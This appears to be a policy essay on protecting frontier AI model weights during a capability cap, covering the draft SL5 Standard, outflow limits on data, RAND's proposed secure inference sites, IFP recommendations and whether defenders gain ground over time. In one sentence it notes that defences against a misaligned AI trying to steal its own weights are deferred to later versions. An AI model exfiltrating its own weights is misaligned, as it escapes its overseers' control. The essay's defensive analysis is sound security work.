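The most detailed public plan that uses an outflow limit is the *SL5 Standard*, which the SL5 Task Force released as a preliminary draft in 2026. About 100 people now work on the technical side of the task force, including security engineers from the leading laboratories. The draft adds requirements to an existing US government catalogue of security controls and concentrates on measures that owners must plan years ahead.

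An SL5 site has no connection to any outside network. It contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the machines that handle the weights directly. Each enclave must be in a single building and have its limit on outgoing data built into hardware. Only tested and digitally signed software can run there. Engineers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so they experiment on the wider secure network, where they can use the model but can't reach the weights.

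The other requirements include:

- buildings with almost no windows, shielding against radio signals and double-door entrances;
- two authorised people present at all times, with new checks every 13 months on staff who have the most sensitive access;
- approval by two people before anyone carries out a sensitive operation on the weights;
- two encryption devices from different suppliers on every connection between sites;
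- AI chips that can prove their identity and refuse unauthorised software.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within the outflow limit. Owners can put the systems that need the most data inside the enclave, summarise results before sending them out, and remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A model can also send out a short experiment plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

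The draft calls for a limit on outgoing data low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but leaves the exact threshold as an open question. It is meant to stop attackers who spend years on one operation, but it doesn't specify how many years the site should hold out. One owner could choose a limit meant to hold for one year and another a limit meant to hold for ten, and both might claim to meet the standard. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, comes closer to what a cap needs, because it defines security levels partly by how fast weights can be copied out.

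Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against a state. They don't know whether suitable chips will be ready in time. It is also unclear how far a certificate can be trusted if the company's own security chief issues it. Under a cap, the other parties would presumably want someone else to check. Thiergart and colleagues leave defences aimed specifically at misaligned AI, which might try to steal its own weights, for later versions.

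The draft allows internal use but no publicly accessible systems on the secure network, so a company couldn't sell access to the model over the internet from such a site. That would suit a closed research programme much better than Plan A's companies, and jbash's doubts that laboratories would accept such measures apply fairly strongly here.

Older standards don't fill the gaps. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most commonly used ones weren't designed for AI training. NIST has begun its own analysis. The first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), came out in July and covers threats and security gaps in purpose-built AI infrastructure. Comments were due by late September.

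### How long secure sites take to build

Thiergart and colleagues now aim for 2028 or 2029 and want laboratories to be able to put SL5 into operation within six months of deciding to. They warn that owners can't add the buildings, chips or trained staff at short notice.

A smaller site that only runs finished models would be easier to secure. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed purpose-built SL5 sites that could be constructed now with existing technology. They would use devices that let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. The sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergencies and pilot projects, not general use.

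These restrictions suit a pause quite well, since the owner of a ceiling model might run it unchanged for five years. Software that doesn't change gives attackers fewer new flaws to exploit, though the owner would still need a safe way to fix the old ones.

RAND also says how many years its protection would last, which almost nobody else does. According to IFP, RAND's researchers have "high confidence" that such a site can protect weights for five years of operation. If high confidence means a 90% chance (RAND gives no figure) and the theft rate stays constant, the site has a 79% chance of protecting them for eleven years. That is much better than Greenblatt's two-year standard would give, but the five-year estimate comes from the people who designed the site, and nobody has yet built one and tested it by attacking it.

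IFP wants the government to build the first facility secured to SL4 or SL5. Its report recommends that defence and intelligence agencies and CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them there. AI companies and chipmakers could provide the hardware, and in an emergency a company could move a highly sensitive model into the facility. According to IFP, RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a larger version $277–345 million.

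This would help protect the closed models covered by MIRI's draft, which already exist. Governments could move them into a few secure sites soon after signing, without waiting to rebuild every data centre. The companies would have to delete their other copies, and the move would achieve nothing if someone had already stolen the weights.

Sites that can also train models would cost far more. An essay on a national "security sprint", also published by IFP, proposes a feasibility study, then small prototypes that run models but don't train them, then full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. The agencies would coordinate the work over two to three years, but the essay doesn't guarantee that the full-scale sites would be ready by then.

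A cap would need verification, and equipment that lets outsiders verify what a data centre is doing can give attackers and disloyal insiders new ways in. Because of this risk, which it mentions only in a note, IFP recommends one site for testing verification and a different one for the highest security. The parties to a cap couldn't separate the two so neatly, because the most capable models, which need the highest security, are also the ones inspectors most need to check. Engineers would have to design the inspection equipment and the security together, and each government would need to trust equipment that the other had helped to choose.

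### Whether time favours attackers or defenders

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. In May 2025 Thiergart called it a milestone that someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the core of Linux, the operating system most servers run. A little over a year later, Rescorla wrote in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that existing models could already mount sophisticated attacks.

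Defenders can use the same models to search their own code before it goes into use, and developers can give them a new model before attackers get it. IFP thinks defenders may be able to keep an advantage over attackers in cybersecurity for this reason, and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a government programme that provides 30 days of early access.

But finding a flaw doesn't fix it. ARI (2026) notes that Anthropic has had professional contractors check every bug report produced by its Mythos model. ARI also argues that weaknesses in AI infrastructure span multiple companies, so no company can defend against them alone. The IFP essay on the sprint warns that attackers can start using a new tool immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and install it on critical systems.

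Under a cap, defenders would no longer get early access to better models, but new models would also stop exposing flaws that earlier ones couldn't find. An invented example suggests the second effect could matter more. Suppose a site's software contains 100 serious flaws that the best available model can find, and the defenders fix half of the remaining flaws each year. In a race, a new model exposes another 50 each year, so the number stays at 100. If models stop improving and the software doesn't change, about three flaws are left after five years and probably none after eleven.

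The example assumes that models stop getting better at finding flaws. But people would find better ways to use the same model, and any change to the software could introduce new flaws. Attackers also need only one flaw, and they might find it in the first year, when there are still a hundred. The defenders would then benefit from more time only if they kept the weights out of reach until they had finished most of the repairs.

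The risk would be greater if a government broke out of the cap by secretly training a model above the ceiling. That model could find flaws in rivals' defences that no lawful model had been able to find. A site whose safety depended on having no remaining flaws might then fail quickly, but a limit on outgoing data might still hold because it is designed to work after all the defences inside the site have failed.

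### What would show that defenders are catching up

Frontier AI capabilities have never been frozen, so there is no direct evidence that a freeze would help defenders. During a cap, inspectors could repeatedly run the same model on the same system, with the same amount of computing power, and count the serious flaws it finds. A steady fall in that number would be useful evidence that the cap was helping. If the number didn't fall after several years of repairs, the defenders wouldn't be catching up. Inspectors could also compare how long owners take to fix a known flaw with how long attackers take to exploit it, and count how often defenders find a flaw first.

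The IFP essay recommends that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA stage attacks on important AI systems every quarter to test the whole site. They would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords. Companies would have to repair serious weaknesses quickly.

Even this would provide little evidence about very low theft rates. If twenty quarterly exercises over five years all failed to reach the weights, the chance of success per attack could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With one comparable real attempt a year, a 90% chance of secrecy over five years requires a chance of success per attack of about 2%. To show that it was below 2%, the agencies would need about 150 failed attacks in a row, or 37 years of quarterly exercises. Tests of individual parts, such as the device that limits outgoing data, can be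 repeated thousands of times and would provide stronger evidence, but only about those parts.

Researchers could test the basic idea before any cap exists. Each year, they could use the same open model, whose abilities can't change unless someone retrains it, to search two programs for flaws. One program would get no new features, and its developers would repair every flaw the model found. The other would still be adding features. If the first program became much harder to attack and the second didn't, that would support using software that gets repairs but no new features at sites that hold capped models. The test wouldn't show how well those sites would hold up against a state with a better model.
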